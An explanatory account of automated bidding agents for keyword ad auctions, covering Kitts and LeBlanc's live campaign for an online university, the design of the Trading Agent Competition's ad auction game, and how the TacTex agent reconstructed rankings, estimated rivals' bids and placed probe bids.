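Kitts and LeBlanc called a model degenerate if it failed any of several tests. Some tests checked that the model made economic sense. Its predicted clicks had to be above zero at position 1 and fall as the ad moved down the list. It could not predict a position better than 1 for a bid of zero, and it had to predict better positions for higher bids. The agent also set aside a small share of its observations, predicted them from the rest, and required the average percentage error to stay below a limit.

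When the model for a keyword at a given hour was degenerate, the agent stopped looking for the most profitable bid and placed probe bids to collect better data. The keyword still cost money, so the agent had to estimate that cost for its budget. If the same keyword had working models for other hours, the agent estimated the missing cost from their trend over time. Otherwise, it used an average.

Good bidding can lead to degenerate models. If the agent holds position 1 for a week because it is the best position, all its new observations come from there. They measure clicks at position 1 but not how fast clicks decline at lower positions, so almost any slope fits them. The old observations from other positions lose weight every hour. The fitted curve may eventually slope the wrong way and fail the tests, which makes the agent try other positions.

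Kitts and LeBlanc tried two ways of choosing the probes. The simpler one picked a position at random, with equal probability. The other was interval estimation, a method that Leslie Kaelbling published in 1993. In its usual form, it calculates a range of plausible payoffs for each option and picks the option with the highest upper bound. An option with few trials has a wide range, which makes it more likely to be picked, and each trial then narrows the range. Kitts and LeBlanc used the method to pick the positions that would reduce the upper bound on their models' error. They said that both methods performed well, but gave no figures to compare them.

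Kitts and LeBlanc also pointed out that the agent has to keep exploring positions it has already measured, because the profit from a position changes as rivals come and go. Most learning problems of this kind do not have this difficulty. A program that tests slot machines with fixed odds, for example, can eventually stop testing.

### The live test

The client, which Kitts and LeBlanc called Alpha Online University, was an accredited online university offering degrees in business and information technology. It put $500 a month into a trial of nine keywords. From August until September 14, 2003, a marketing analyst logged on to Overture and adjusted the bids by hand. From September 15 to October 30, the agent set the bids, with a new plan every hour.

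The university had no profit figures for individual keywords, so Kitts and LeBlanc estimated from its past results that a visitor was worth $2.97. The agent used that value for all nine keywords, so the live test did not test the agent's own revenue estimates. The table gives daily averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Analyst | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks a day | 10.86 (6.24) | 40.03 (13.93) |
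| Spending a day | $18.41 ($10.12) | $16.68 ($4.98) |
| Cost per click | $1.74 ($0.42) | $0.46 ($0.17) |

Clicks nearly quadrupled while spending fell slightly. In a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two sets of daily figures by rank, the changes in clicks and cost per click were significant at the 1% level, but the change in spending was not.

Most of the clicks came from two keywords, "clep test" and "learn java". CLEP is a set of exams that earn college credit. Kitts and LeBlanc listed the price of the top position for each keyword and the hourly clicks their model predicted there. The table below multiplies those clicks by 24 to show how many clicks a full day in the top position would produce and what they would cost.

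| Keyword | Price per click at the top | Predicted clicks a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| clep test | $0.20 | 9.6 | $1.92 |
| learn java | $0.93 | 4.8 | $4.46 |
| college credit for service | $0.10 | 0.4 | $0.04 |
| transfer credit | $0.11 | 0.4 | $0.04 |
| military education | $0.36 | 0.4 | $0.13 |
| master in education | $2.55 | 1.8 | $4.59 |
| education degree online | $2.90 | 0.2 | $0.70 |
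| online master degree program | $3.04 | 1.4 | $4.23 |
| master degree online | $5.50 | 14.4 | $79.20 |

An agent that values every click at $2.97 would lose $2.53 a click in the top position for "master degree online" and spend five days' budget in one day. It would do better in the top position for "clep test", where it would earn $2.77 a click and spend less than $2 a day.

However, these estimates imply that all nine keywords at the top would bring 33 clicks a day, fewer than the 40 the agent averaged. Either the estimates are too low or they describe a quiet hour.

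The data show that the agent's clicks were much cheaper than the analyst's. It is less certain that the agent caused all of the change, because the test compared one stretch of weeks with the next. The agent took over in mid-September, when the academic year was getting under way and interest in courses and exams may have been rising. Rivals may also have left or changed their bids. The significance tests establish only that the two periods differed, not why. They also treat each day as independent evidence, although the days in each period shared the same rivals and largely the same bids.

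The test also can't show which part of the agent produced the gain. Overture's prices were public, so a person could have noticed that the top position for "clep test" cost 20 cents and moved the money there in an afternoon. That one change might have produced much of the gain without any hourly planning or neural networks. Kitts and LeBlanc did not compare the agent with a simpler program.

The largest doubt is about what the clicks were worth. Using their estimate of profit per click, Kitts and LeBlanc calculated that daily profit had risen from $13.52 to $101.00. In a note, however, they called the figure unrealistically high and said that they did not know how much profit the experiment had made.

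Their caution was sensible, because the value of $2.97 was an average from a typical campaign and the agent had moved spending towards unusual keywords. Someone who types "learn java" may want a free tutorial, while someone who types "master degree online" is looking for what the university sells. Other advertisers were bidding 27 times as much for "master degree online" as for "clep test", which suggests that they expected those visitors to be worth far more. An agent that assumes all clicks are equally valuable will buy the cheapest ones, which may be cheap because they are worth less.

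If the analyst's clicks were worth $2.97 each, they earned about $13.80 a day after costs. The agent's 40 clicks would have matched that profit at only 76 cents each, about a quarter of the assumed value. So the agent may well have been more profitable even if its visitors were much less likely to enroll, but there are no enrollment data to confirm this.

The standard deviation of daily spending halved, from about $10 to $5, and this fall does not depend on the value of a click. Average spending also came closer to the target of $16 a day. Kitts and LeBlanc had not expected these changes and attributed them to the hourly replanning. In their example, the agent plans to spend $500 over the next 24 hours, or $20.83 an hour, but a rush of visitors uses up $100 in the first hour. That is $79.17 too much, so the plan for the following 24 hours drops to $420.83. After a quiet hour, the agent raises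 its plan in the same way.

The university seems to have been satisfied with the results. After seeing them in late October, it asked Kitts and LeBlanc to stop the experiment and start again with more money and more keywords.

### Gaps without a rule

During the campaign, Kitts and LeBlanc noticed that the agent kept settling into gaps, although it had no rule like GoToast's for finding them.

The behavior follows from the objective and the list of bids the agent considered. In the earlier Overture example, the bids were $3.09, $1.43, $1.42 and $1.41, a click was worth $4.00, and the top four positions brought 8, 4, 2 and 1 clicks an hour. With these values, the agent compares four bids above the minimum price.

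| Bid | Position | Profit an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1.42 | 4 | $2.58 |
| $1.43 | 3 | $5.14 |
| $1.44 | 2 | $10.24 |
| $3.10 | 1 | $7.20 |

Each step up through the cluster costs a cent more per click and doubles the clicks. The step to the top also doubles the clicks but costs another $1.66 per click, which is too much, so the agent stops just above the cluster, at the lower edge of the gap. If a click were worth $6.00, the top position would earn $23.20 an hour and position 2 only $18.24, so the agent would bid for the top position.

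The agent bids one cent above the rival below, so it takes the cheap position without jamming the rival above. Its objective does not reward raising a competitor's costs.

Kitts and LeBlanc illustrated the behavior with one auction, for "master in education" at 12:43 pm on October 1, 2003, and described it as typical. They used the behavior as a quick check that the agent was working but did not count how often it happened. The campaign ran on Overture, where the agent could see every price point. In a sealed auction, the smooth position curve would have hidden the gaps, so the example is little evidence of whether the agent could have found them on Google.

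Kitts and LeBlanc (2004) presented a bidding agent and a simulator in *A Trading Agent and Simulator for Keyword Auctions*, at an academic conference on software agents in New York. A simulator can run the same weeks twice, once with each of two bidders, which is impossible in a live campaign. The organizers, AAMAS (2004), scheduled the demonstration papers for July 21. Two years later, Kitts organized a live contest between bidding agents, a forerunner of the Trading Agent Competition's ad auction game.

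## The ad auction game of the Trading Agent Competition

In the contest that Kitts organized in 2006, each entrant's agent ran a live campaign for 24 hours, bidding on a given set of keywords through adCenter, Microsoft's search advertising system, with real money and real searchers. Jordan and Wellman, in *Designing an Ad Auctions Game for the Trading Agent Competition*, grant that no test could be more realistic. But, like any live campaign, the contest could not be repeated.

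Yahoo tried out changes to its auction in Cassini, a simulator that could rerun the same day any number of times. In *A Simulation Framework for Evaluating Designs for Sponsored Search Markets*, Acharya, Krishnamurthy and colleagues explain that live tests could use only a small share of Yahoo's searches, and that an advertiser's ads also ran outside the test, which made the effect on its budget hard to isolate. Cassini took a sequence of real searches from Yahoo's logs, matched them with real ads and bids, and drew clicks at random from probabilities estimated on past data. When Yahoo tested ranking rules both in Cassini and live, the two sets of results moved in the same direction.

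Cassini was unsuitable for comparing bidding agents because its advertisers did not respond to each other. To account for reactions to a new rule, Yahoo interviewed a sample of advertisers, estimated where their bids would settle, and entered those bids before the run. Researchers outside Yahoo also could not use the system.

Researchers could write their own simulators, as Kitts and LeBlanc had, but they would also have to invent realistic rivals, and results from different simulators are hard to compare (Pardoe, Chakraborty and Stone, 2010, *TacTex09*). A tournament helps with both problems because each team enters an agent that competes against the other teams' agents. The Trading Agent Competition had run such tournaments since 2000, with games about travel booking and supply chains. Jordan and Wellman, at the University of Michigan, designed its ad auction game, which first ran in 2009.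 They planned to publish the server's code and asked teams to post their agents so that anyone could replay the contest.

### The market and the auctions

Eight agents act as online retailers of home entertainment equipment. Three invented manufacturers (Flat, Lioneer and PG) each make a TV, an audio system and a DVD player, which gives nine products. A game lasts 60 simulated days of ten seconds each, and the agent with the highest profit wins.

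According to *An Empirical Study of the Ad Auction Game* (Hertz, 2012), the server simulates 10,000 users for each of the nine products, and each user's preference stays the same throughout the game. A query can name one of three manufacturers, one of three components, both or neither, which gives 16 possible queries. The query "null:dvd" comes from a user who searched for "DVD" without naming a manufacturer.

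Each day, an agent submits a bid for each query and chooses an ad, which is either generic or targeted at one product. It can also set a spending limit for each query and another for the whole day. The page has room for five ads.

The server ranks ads by their squashed bids:

squashed bid = (click probability)^χ × bid

cost per click = next bid × (next ad's click probability ÷ own click probability)^χ

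The number χ controls how much click probability counts in the ranking. At 0 the server ranks by bid alone, and at 1 it uses the weighted rule that Varian described. In the earlier example of that rule, an advertiser bidding $2.00 with a 5% click rate beat one bidding $3.00 with a 3% click rate. With χ at 0.5, their squashed bids are 0.447 and 0.520, so the $3.00 bidder wins and pays $2.58. The $2.00 bidder wins once χ exceeds about 0.79. The server picks χ at random for each game and announces it at the start.

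Each query also has a minimum squashed bid, so an advertiser with a lower click probability has to bid more to appear. In Jordan and Wellman's design, the server announced these minimums too, but Hertz's agent for the 2011 tournament estimated them.

### The searchers

A user starts inactive and may become an informational searcher, who searches and clicks on ads but does not buy. The user may then become a shopper with one of three levels of focus. The least focused shoppers name neither a manufacturer nor a component in their searches, the middle group names one of the two, and the most focused name both and are the most likely to buy after a click. A user who buys stops searching and later becomes inactive again.

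Most moves between these states happen with fixed daily probabilities. The exceptions are purchases, which depend on the ads, and bursts of up to three days in which many more inactive users start searching.

Each searching user makes one search a day, and an informational searcher, or browser, picks among the three types of query at random. The users behind a query are therefore a changing mixture of shoppers and browsers. Suppose that 300 shoppers and 400 browsers search for "null:dvd", that both groups click equally often, and that 20% of the shoppers' clicks end in a sale. At the game's basic $10 a sale, a click is worth 86 cents on average. If a burst adds 300 browsers, the average falls to 60 cents, so the agent should pay less per click even though it gets more clicks.

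Users read the ads from the top down. They may click an ad they look at, and may buy after clicking. Users who buy stop looking, while each of the others either moves on to the next ad, with a certain probability called the continuation probability, or gives up. If 40% of users click the top ad, a tenth of those buy, and the continuation probability is 50%, then 4% of users leave as buyers and half of the remaining 96% look at the second ad.

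Varian's method of predicting clicks, which multiplies an ad effect by a position effect, is only an approximation in this game, because the number of people who reach position 2 depends on the ad in position 1. Jordan and Wellman had evidence for designing the game this way. One study had found that sequential reading best predicted clicks on ordinary search results, and another that neighbouring ads affected each other's clicks.

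### The click probability

Each advertiser has a base click probability p for each query, which applies to a generic ad in an ordinary position. The actual probability that a user who looks at the ad clicks it is

click probability = p × x ÷ (p × x + 1 − p)

The factor x is the product of a targeting adjustment and a position adjustment. The targeting adjustment is 1 for a generic ad, 1 + T for a targeted ad when the user wants the product it names, and 1 ÷ (1 + T) when the user wants a different one. The position adjustment is 1 in an ordinary position and 1 + B in a promoted one, near the top of the page. The formula multiplies the odds of a click by x, so the probability of a click stays below 100% however large x is.

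If p is 20% and, for illustration, T and B are both 0.5, a targeted ad that matches the user's wish and appears in a promoted position has x = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Its click probability is then 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.8) = 36%.

| Ad | Ordinary position | Promoted position |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, user wants that product | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Generic | 20.0% | 27.3% |
| Targeted, user wants another product | 14.3% | 20.0% |

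For a query that names both manufacturer and component, an ad targeted at that product is better than a generic one. The choice is harder for "null:dvd", which names no manufacturer. If searchers are split equally among the three manufacturers' players, an ad for the Lioneer DVD player in an ordinary position gets clicks from 18.6% of the people who look at it, compared with 20% for a generic ad. The Lioneer ad could still be more profitable for an advertiser that earns more on Lioneer products.

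The server gives each advertiser a manufacturer specialty, which raises its revenue per sale, and a component specialty, which raises the chance that a click ends in a sale.

At the start of each game, the server also draws the hidden parameters: a base click probability for each advertiser on each query, 128 in all, and a continuation probability for each of the 16 queries. The game's specification gives their distributions, so an agent knows the formulas and only has to estimate the values, whereas an advertiser on Google did not have this information. Acharya and colleagues had warned that in the Cassini simulator, an auction design that used the simulator's own click model would similarly tend to look better than it was. Hertz later changed the game's settings to see which agents could cope.

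### The sales capacity

Jordan and Wellman thought that most advertisers' budgets were soft limits to protect against a flood of poor clicks. They also wanted the value of a click to fall as an agent bought more clicks. Each advertiser in the game therefore has a low, medium or high sales capacity instead of a fixed budget.

The capacity covers sales of all products over five days, including the current one. An advertiser can exceed it, but then its conversion rate falls by half a percent with each further sale:

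conversion rate = normal rate × 0.995^(sales in five days − capacity)

If 20% of clicks normally end in a sale worth $10, a click is worth $2.00 until the advertiser reaches its capacity. The value falls to $1.56 when the advertiser is 50 sales over capacity and $1.21 at 100 over, while the search engine charges as much as before. In the game's scenario, the value falls because a retailer with low stock puts customers on a waiting list, and some of them change their minds.

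This rule makes all the agent's decisions depend on one another. DVD players sold on Monday count against the capacity until Friday, and on any of those days they can reduce the value of a click on a TV ad. An agent that found the best bid for each query separately would sell too much and pay for clicks that cost more than they earned.

### What the designers left out

Advertisers on a real search engine have to find good keywords among a huge number, and one keyword can match many different searches. In the game, an agent bids directly on each of the 16 queries. It cannot write its ad text or improve its landing page, the page a searcher reaches after clicking. Jordan and Wellman left out keyword discovery and landing pages for lack of good models of them. They also expected that an advertiser could improve its landing page without much regard to its rivals' actions, so researchers could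 study that problem separately.

Other teams wrote the rival agents to win, but no one loses real money on a bad bid, and the same eight advertisers compete for all 60 days. Bids change only once a day, which rules out the penny-by-penny bidding wars that autobidders fought within minutes on Overture. The simulated search engine also uses each advertiser's exact click probability, which a real one has to estimate.

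### What an agent is told

Before the first day, an agent learns its own specialties and capacity, but not those of its rivals. It then gets a daily report. For each query, the report lists the agent's own impressions, clicks, conversions and average cost per click, along with each advertiser's ad and its average position.

The report omits the rivals' bids, spending limits, impressions, clicks and sales, as well as the number of people who searched. Its information is also two days old when an agent's bids take effect, because on day 10, for example, the agent receives the results of day 9 and submits its bids for day 11 (Berg, Greenwald and colleagues, 2010, *A First Approach to Autonomous Bidding in Ad Auctions*).

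Pardoe and colleagues published the full results for the query "null:dvd" on one day of the 2009 finals. The table lists the advertisers in order of their squashed bids, with amounts in dollars.

| Advertiser | Bid | Squashed bid | Spending limit | Cost per click | Impressions | Clicks | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetroClick | 0.315 | 0.109 | 50.93 | 0.310 | 426 | 164 | 16 |
| QuakTAC | 0.266 | 0.107 | none | 0.194 | 718 | 156 | 6 |
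| TacTex | 0.235 | 0.091 | 0.236 | 0.201 | 77 | 1 | 0 |
| UMTac09 | 0.216 | 0.078 | 7.583 | 0.209 | 700 | 36 | 6 |
| munsey | 0.190 | 0.075 | none | 0.174 | 718 | 16 | 2 |
| epflagent | 0.214 | 0.068 | none | 0.184 | 641 | 3 | 0 |
| AstonTAC | 0.158 | 0.059 | 500.00 | 0.133 | 292 | 1 | 0 |
| Schlemazl | 0.062 | 0.020 | 5.617 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On this day 718 people searched. TacTex got its only click after 77 searches, and its ad disappeared because a second click would have taken it past its limit. The three ads below moved up, and epflagent's ad entered at position 5. MetroClick's ad disappeared after 426 searches and UMTac09's after 700. Schlemazl was then fifth, but its bid was below the minimum. Because of squashing, epflagent ranked below munsey despite bidding more.

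TacTex saw its own row, apart from the squashed bid. For the other seven advertisers, it saw only this:

| Advertiser | Ad | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| MetroClick | generic | 1.000 |
| QuakTAC | Lioneer DVD | 1.593 |
| UMTac09 | generic | 2.719 |
| munsey | generic | 3.675 |
| epflagent | generic | 4.510 |
| AstonTAC | generic | 4.938 |
| Schlemazl | Flat DVD | – |

The averages are misleading because they cover only the time when an ad was on the page. TacTex was in position 3 for all of its 77 impressions, so its average was 3.000. UMTac09 bid too little to pass TacTex, but it moved up as TacTex and then MetroClick ran out of budget, and it finished with a better average, 2.719. An agent that ranked its rivals by average position would conclude that UMTac09 had outbid TacTex.

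QuakTAC's 19.4 cents a click is also an average. The squashed bids imply that it paid about 22.6 cents while TacTex was just below it, 19.4 cents after UMTac09 took that place, and 18.6 cents at the end of the day.

TacTex's own figure of 20.1 cents was exact because it came from one click. It was the price point, on TacTex's scale, of the advertiser just below, UMTac09, which had bid 21.6 cents. The report did not show whose price point it was, or that another 641 people had searched after TacTex's ad disappeared. TacTex, which went on to win the tournament, had deliberately set its limit at 23.6 cents, using the bid as a probe that cost it 20 cents.

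## TacTex: reconstructing the market and placing probe bids

TacTex's 20-cent probe on "null:dvd" returned one price and a list of misleading averages. Pardoe and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin designed the agent to work out most of what the report omits before it chooses a bid. Some modules estimate what happened the day before and what will happen next, and the others turn those estimates into bids.

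### Recovering the ranking from average positions

For each query, TacTex first needs the order of the squashed bids and the part of the day when each ad was shown. Without these, it cannot determine which advertiser's bid set the price it paid or how many people searched.

The server calculates an ad's average position by dividing the sum of its positions over all impressions by the number of impressions. It sends the result with enough decimal places for a program to recover the original fraction. For example, UMTac09's average, which rounds to 2.719, is 1,903/700. It had 700 impressions that day: 77 in position 4, 349 in position 3 and 274 in position 2, and these positions add up to 1,903.

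The program gets the fraction in its lowest terms, so a common factor may be missing. QuakTAC's fraction is 572/359, for example, but it had 718 impressions, twice 359. MetroClick stayed in position 1 whenever its ad was on the page, so its fraction is 1/1, which fits any number of impressions.

Pardoe and colleagues explain in a technical report that TacTex finds the missing factors by building the ranking from the top, one advertiser at a time, trying possible factors and possible orders in which the advertisers reached their spending limits. When its guesses contradict each other, it changes the latest one. An ad can only move up during the day, as ads above it run out of money, so an advertiser whose average position was 2.719 cannot have started higher than third. MetroClick must therefore have started first and QuakTAC second, but either TacTex or UMTac09 could have started third.

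Suppose TacTex puts UMTac09 third and assumes that QuakTAC had 359 impressions and that UMTac09 ran out of money before QuakTAC did. Both ads were on the page from the first search, so UMTac09 would have had fewer than 359 impressions. Its fraction requires at least 700, so TacTex drops this combination and tries another.

The search is limited to 300 milliseconds per query and finds no solution in about 1% of cases. More often, several solutions fit. TacTex then favors those with few user searches in total and several ads still on the page at the end of the day, among other criteria. The solution it chooses is usually correct or very close.

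For "null:dvd", the solution supplied the total number of searches and identified the 20.1 cents as UMTac09's price point, the two facts missing from the report.

Hertz described this method in 2012 as tailored to the game. This had already proved a drawback in 2010, when the organizers replaced the exact averages with averages over ten randomly chosen moments of the day. Pardoe (2011) reports in *Adaptive Trading Agent Strategies Using Market Experience* that TacTex could then no longer recover the rankings and impressions accurately.

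### Searchers and click rates

The value of a click depends on what share of the people searching are shoppers rather than browsers, who never buy. TacTex estimates this share with particle filters. A particle filter tracks a hidden quantity by keeping many weighted guesses, called particles, and updating them with each observation. TacTex runs one filter with 1,000 particles for each of the nine products. Each particle divides the product's 10,000 users among the game's user states.

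Every day TacTex draws 1,000 new guesses from the old ones, picking higher-weighted guesses more often. Within each guess it moves users between states at random, using the probabilities in the game's specification. The probability that a user buys depends on the ads, so TacTex takes that probability from past games.

It then weights the guesses by how well they fit the number of searches for the query that names both the manufacturer and the component, such as "lioneer:dvd". All of the most focused shoppers make that search, and each browser has a one-in-three chance of making it. The following example compares three guesses when 500 people made the search.

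| Browsers | Most focused shoppers | Expected searches | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 300 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 200 | 500 | 0.82 |
| 600 | 350 | 550 | 0.0001 |

The last guess is almost certainly wrong. The other two fit almost equally well, so a single day's count cannot separate them, even though one has 50% more shoppers. Later days can help, because browsers and shoppers move between states at different rates.

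In one game of the 2009 finals, TacTex's estimates for one product followed the true numbers very closely and caught every burst of new searchers. For another product, TacTex had inaccurate counts of the total searches on some days and missed a burst, but its estimates recovered over the next few days.

TacTex also estimates two hidden parameters for each query, its own click probability and the continuation probability. It has to fit them together, since an ad in position 3 may get few clicks because it is unattractive or because few people read that far. Results from different positions help tell these explanations apart. Suppose 500 people search and the ad gets 100 clicks in position 1, where everyone looks at it. Its click probability is then about 20%. If it gets 45 clicks in position 2 on another day with 500 searches, about 225 people must have looked at it, so roughly 45% of searchers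 read past the top ad.

TacTex estimates the two values from a grid of possible pairs. It weights each pair by how probable all the click counts so far would be if that pair were true, then takes the weighted average. The estimate usually falls between the true value and the average value in the game's specification. TacTex never sees its rivals' clicks, so it assumes that their click probabilities are average.

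### Two estimates of rivals' bids

Rivals' bids are harder to estimate because the rules by which they change aren't public. Most bids change gradually, but some jump. TacTex has the order of the bids and, if it got a click, usually the price point just below its own. Pardoe and colleagues designed two estimators independently and used both.

The joint estimator is another particle filter, with 1,000 guesses for each query, each containing a bid for every rival. A standard particle filter first updates each guess using known rules for how the hidden quantities change, then weights it by the new observation. The joint estimator has no such rules for rivals' bids, so it uses the observation to correct the guesses.

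Suppose one guess for "null:dvd" contained the prices in the third column below, in cents on TacTex's scale. TacTex had bid 23.5 cents, taken third place and paid 20.1 cents. The last column shows the rivals' squashed bids on the same scale.

| Rival | True rank | Guess | Repaired guess | Actual price point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetroClick | 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.1 |
| QuakTAC | 2 | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
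| UMTac09 | 4 | 25.0 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| munsey | 5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 19.4 |
| epflagent | 6 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.6 |
| AstonTAC | 7 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Schlemazl | not shown | 14.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

UMTac09 was just below TacTex, so its price becomes 20.1 cents. QuakTAC was above TacTex, so 22 cents is too low, and the estimator draws a new price at random between 23.5 and 30, the prices on either side of second place. Schlemazl's ad never appeared, so the estimator gives it a random price below all the others. Correcting one price can make another wrong, so the estimator goes through the list 20 times.

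It leaves munsey and epflagent alone, because both are below 20.1 cents as they should be, even though they are in the wrong order. The weighting takes care of that:

weight = product over all rivals of e^(−d² ÷ 4.9)

Here d is the number of places between a rival's rank in the guess and its true rank. If two rivals are each one place out, the guess gets about two thirds of the weight it would get with the correct order. Strictly, a guess in the wrong order is impossible and should get no weight, but Pardoe and colleagues keep such guesses because very few may have exactly the right order.

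The separate estimator treats each rival on its own. It keeps a probability for each of 100 possible bids between zero and $3.75, spaced closely at the low end, where most bids are, and widely at the top. To predict a rival's next bid, it assumes that one of three things happens:

- With probability 0.1, the bid jumps to any of the 100 values, all equally likely.
- With probability 0.5, it moves a little from the previous day's bid.
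- With probability 0.4, it moves a little from the bid of five days earlier.

The last case is included because the sales capacity covers five days, which pushes many agents into a five-day cycle. A small move follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about two and a half steps on the scale of 100 values. That is roughly 3 cents for a bid near 20 cents and 22 cents for a bid near $3. Pardoe and colleagues chose the three probabilities in tests before the tournament so that the estimator would work against many kinds of rivals.

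The estimator then corrects the prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(bid = v, given the ranking) ∝ P(ranking, if the bid is v) × P(bid = v)

Suppose a rival bid 20 cents yesterday and 50 cents five days ago, and today it ranked above TacTex, which bid 23.5 cents. The rival must have bid more than 23.5 cents today.

| How the bid moved | Before the ranking | After the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A little from 20 cents | 50% | 14% |
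| A little from 50 cents | 40% | 72% |
| A jump to any value | 10% | 14% |

A single comparison is therefore enough to make a return to the old bid the most likely explanation. Comparisons with the other rivals are less decisive, because TacTex does not know their bids either. For each possible bid v, the estimator uses its current estimate of the other rival's bid to calculate the probability that this bid is on the correct side of v. Because those estimates also change, it repeats the calculation ten times.

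Early tests did not show that either estimator was better than the other, but the average of the two did better than both. They make different errors, which partly cancel when averaged. The joint estimator keeps each set of bids consistent but does not account for how a rival tends to behave. The separate estimator accounts for this to some extent, but it wrongly treats the rivals' bids as independent of each other.

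Pardoe later tested both estimators against the true bids in games with a mixed group of seven rivals. The table gives the typical error in cents for each rank after the first five days. For comparison, it also gives the error from always guessing that rank's average bid in earlier games.

| Method | Highest bid | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average from earlier games | 67.8 | 30.2 | 22.8 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
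| Joint estimator | 79.8 | 33.6 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| Separate estimator | 68.5 | 28.9 | 19.0 | 11.9 | 11.0 |

The joint estimator did worse than the average at every rank. Pardoe attributes much of this to occasional very large errors, often early in a game. The separate estimator clearly helped from the third bid down but did not help for the highest bid, which has no upper limit and often changes a lot. Pardoe did not include the average of the two estimators in this test.

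### From estimates to bids

TacTex also predicts when each rival's ad will disappear. If a rival reached its spending limit, TacTex assumes its ad will get the same number of impressions the next day. For example, MetroClick's ad disappeared after 426 searches for "null:dvd", so TacTex predicts that it will do so again. It assumes that all other rivals' ads will stay up all day. It also assumes that each rival will use the ad it has used most often and that the latest estimated bids will hold for the rest of the game.

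Because of the sales capacity, TacTex first plans how many sales to make and then works out the bids. For each query, it calculates the expected sales, cost and revenue in each of the eight places, using the most profitable ad for each place. It sets the bid for each place at the midpoint of the range of bids that would win it.

With the actual price points for "null:dvd", second place corresponds to a bid of 27.9 cents, between the bids of MetroClick and QuakTAC, and third place to 23.9 cents, midway between those of QuakTAC and UMTac09. TacTex joins these points with straight lines. If it expects 16 sales in second place and 10 in third, a target of 13 sales gives a bid of 25.9 cents.

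A bid of 25.9 cents would actually win third place, and no bid wins the place in between. The straight line allows for TacTex's uncertainty about its rivals' bids. If QuakTAC's bid might be a few cents higher or lower than the estimate, the chance of passing it rises gradually with TacTex's bid. Kitts and LeBlanc's agent also used a smooth curve in sealed auctions, but it fitted the curve directly to its own past positions. TacTex starts from separate estimates of its rivals' bids, so its curve is flatter where those bids are far apart and steeper where they are close together.

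The next module divides a day's sales target among the 16 queries. TacTex adds sales from whichever query gives the most profit per extra sale until it reaches the target. This shortcut gave up less than 0.1% of the profit that a full but much slower search would have found. The most profitable query can change when the agent is over capacity. In an example from Pardoe and colleagues, the agent has room for one more sale, which would bring in $10 and cost $8.50 in clicks on one query, or bring in $15 and cost $13.30 on another. The second query earns more, $1.70 against $1.50. If the agent is over capacity and only 90% of the usual sales go through, the clicks cost the same but revenue falls to $9.00 and $13.50. The profits are then $0.50 and $0.20, so the first query is better.

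A higher-level module sets the target for every remaining day of the game. It starts with a fifth of the capacity for each day, then repeatedly raises or lowers one day's target by a single sale, choosing the change that adds the most profit, until no change helps. TacTex uses only the next day's target and replans when the next report arrives, much as Kitts and LeBlanc's agent did every hour.

### Probing queries the agent does not want

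The plan often leaves some queries with no sales. If TacTex stayed out of those auctions, it would still receive its rivals' average positions, but it could not infer from the ranking alone how much they were bidding. For example, MetroClick, QuakTAC and UMTac09 could rank in that order with bids of 28, 27 and 20 cents, or with bids ten times as high.

TacTex places a probe bid on each unwanted query. It picks the rank from 2 to 6 that it has reached least recently and bids the amount it expects will win that rank. It sets the spending limit equal to the bid, so after one click there is usually too little left for another, and the ad disappears for the rest of the day.

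In the "null:dvd" auction, TacTex had about 3 cents left after its click. It learned UMTac09's exact price point, that two rivals were above its own bid of 23.5 cents, and that the rest were below UMTac09. Its count of 77 impressions also helped it reconstruct the day.

TacTex moves its probes from rank to rank to learn an exact price at a different level each time, so none of the ranks it probes goes unchecked for long. A bid that ranks sixth appears on the page only if an ad above it disappears, so it may reveal only the highest rank TacTex could have held. TacTex never probes for first place, so the highest rival's price point stays hidden unless TacTex wins the top position with an ordinary bid.

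Kitts and LeBlanc's agent explored when one of its models failed a test, so how much it explored depended on how its models failed. TacTex explores on a schedule, and only on queries it is not otherwise targeting, because its ordinary bids on the targeted queries already provide new price information.

No reports are available on the first two days of a game, so TacTex uses past games to estimate which bid will win a chosen position. It aims for the fifth position on most queries and a higher one on its specialties.

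### The 2009 final

Fifteen agents entered the semifinals of the first tournament, and the best eight played 80 games in the final. These were the average profits, in thousands of dollars.

| Agent | Average profit | Behind TacTex |
|---|---|---|
| TacTex | 79.9 | – |
| AstonTAC | 76.2 | 3.7 |
| Schlemazl | 75.4 | 4.5 |
| QuakTAC | 74.5 | 5.4 |
| munsey | 71.8 | 8.1 |
| epflagent | 71.7 | 8.2 |
| MetroClick | 70.6 | 9.3 |
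| UMTac09 | 66.9 | 13.0 |

TacTex's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. It typically sold fewer products than its rivals but earned at least 6% more on each. AstonTAC and Schlemazl bought expensive clicks in high positions to concentrate on the manufacturer that paid them a bonus. The remaining agents paid less per click than TacTex but earned much less per sale.

TacTex did not pull ahead until the second half of the games. Pardoe and colleagues suggest that rivals' bidding became more regular as a game went on, which would have improved TacTex's predictions.

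TacTex, with few changes, also won in 2010, by 58.1 thousand to 52.9 thousand, although the new rules had spoiled its method for reconstructing rankings. Hertz, Schain and Mansour (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Trading Agent Robustness*, later changed the game's settings without giving the agents the new values. TacTex and the other leading agents performed well when the click rates, conversion rates and searchers' habits changed. They did worse after more drastic changes, such as a page with room for only one ad.

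### What each part was worth

A tournament win doesn't show which parts of an agent were responsible, so Pardoe and colleagues changed one part of TacTex at a time. They played 50 games with the altered agent and 50 with the original, against seven agents that other teams had published after the tournament. The server repeated the main random draws, so each game with the altered agent was paired with one that had the same hidden parameters and capacities. The table gives most of the results.

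| Change to TacTex | Change in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Same sales target every day | −7,362 | below .001 |
| Always keep five-day sales at 1.4 times capacity | −4,257 | below .001 |
| Assume that rivals have no spending limits | −3,438 | below .001 |
| Use only generic ads | −2,351 | below .001 |
| Raise each day's sales target by 20% | −1,024 | below .001 |
| No user model | −896 | .001 |
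| No probing | −812 | .004 |
| Expect rivals' ads to disappear 10% too early | −772 | .008 |
| Estimate rivals' bids 10% too high | −678 | .010 |
| Estimate rivals' bids 10% too low | −536 | .077 |
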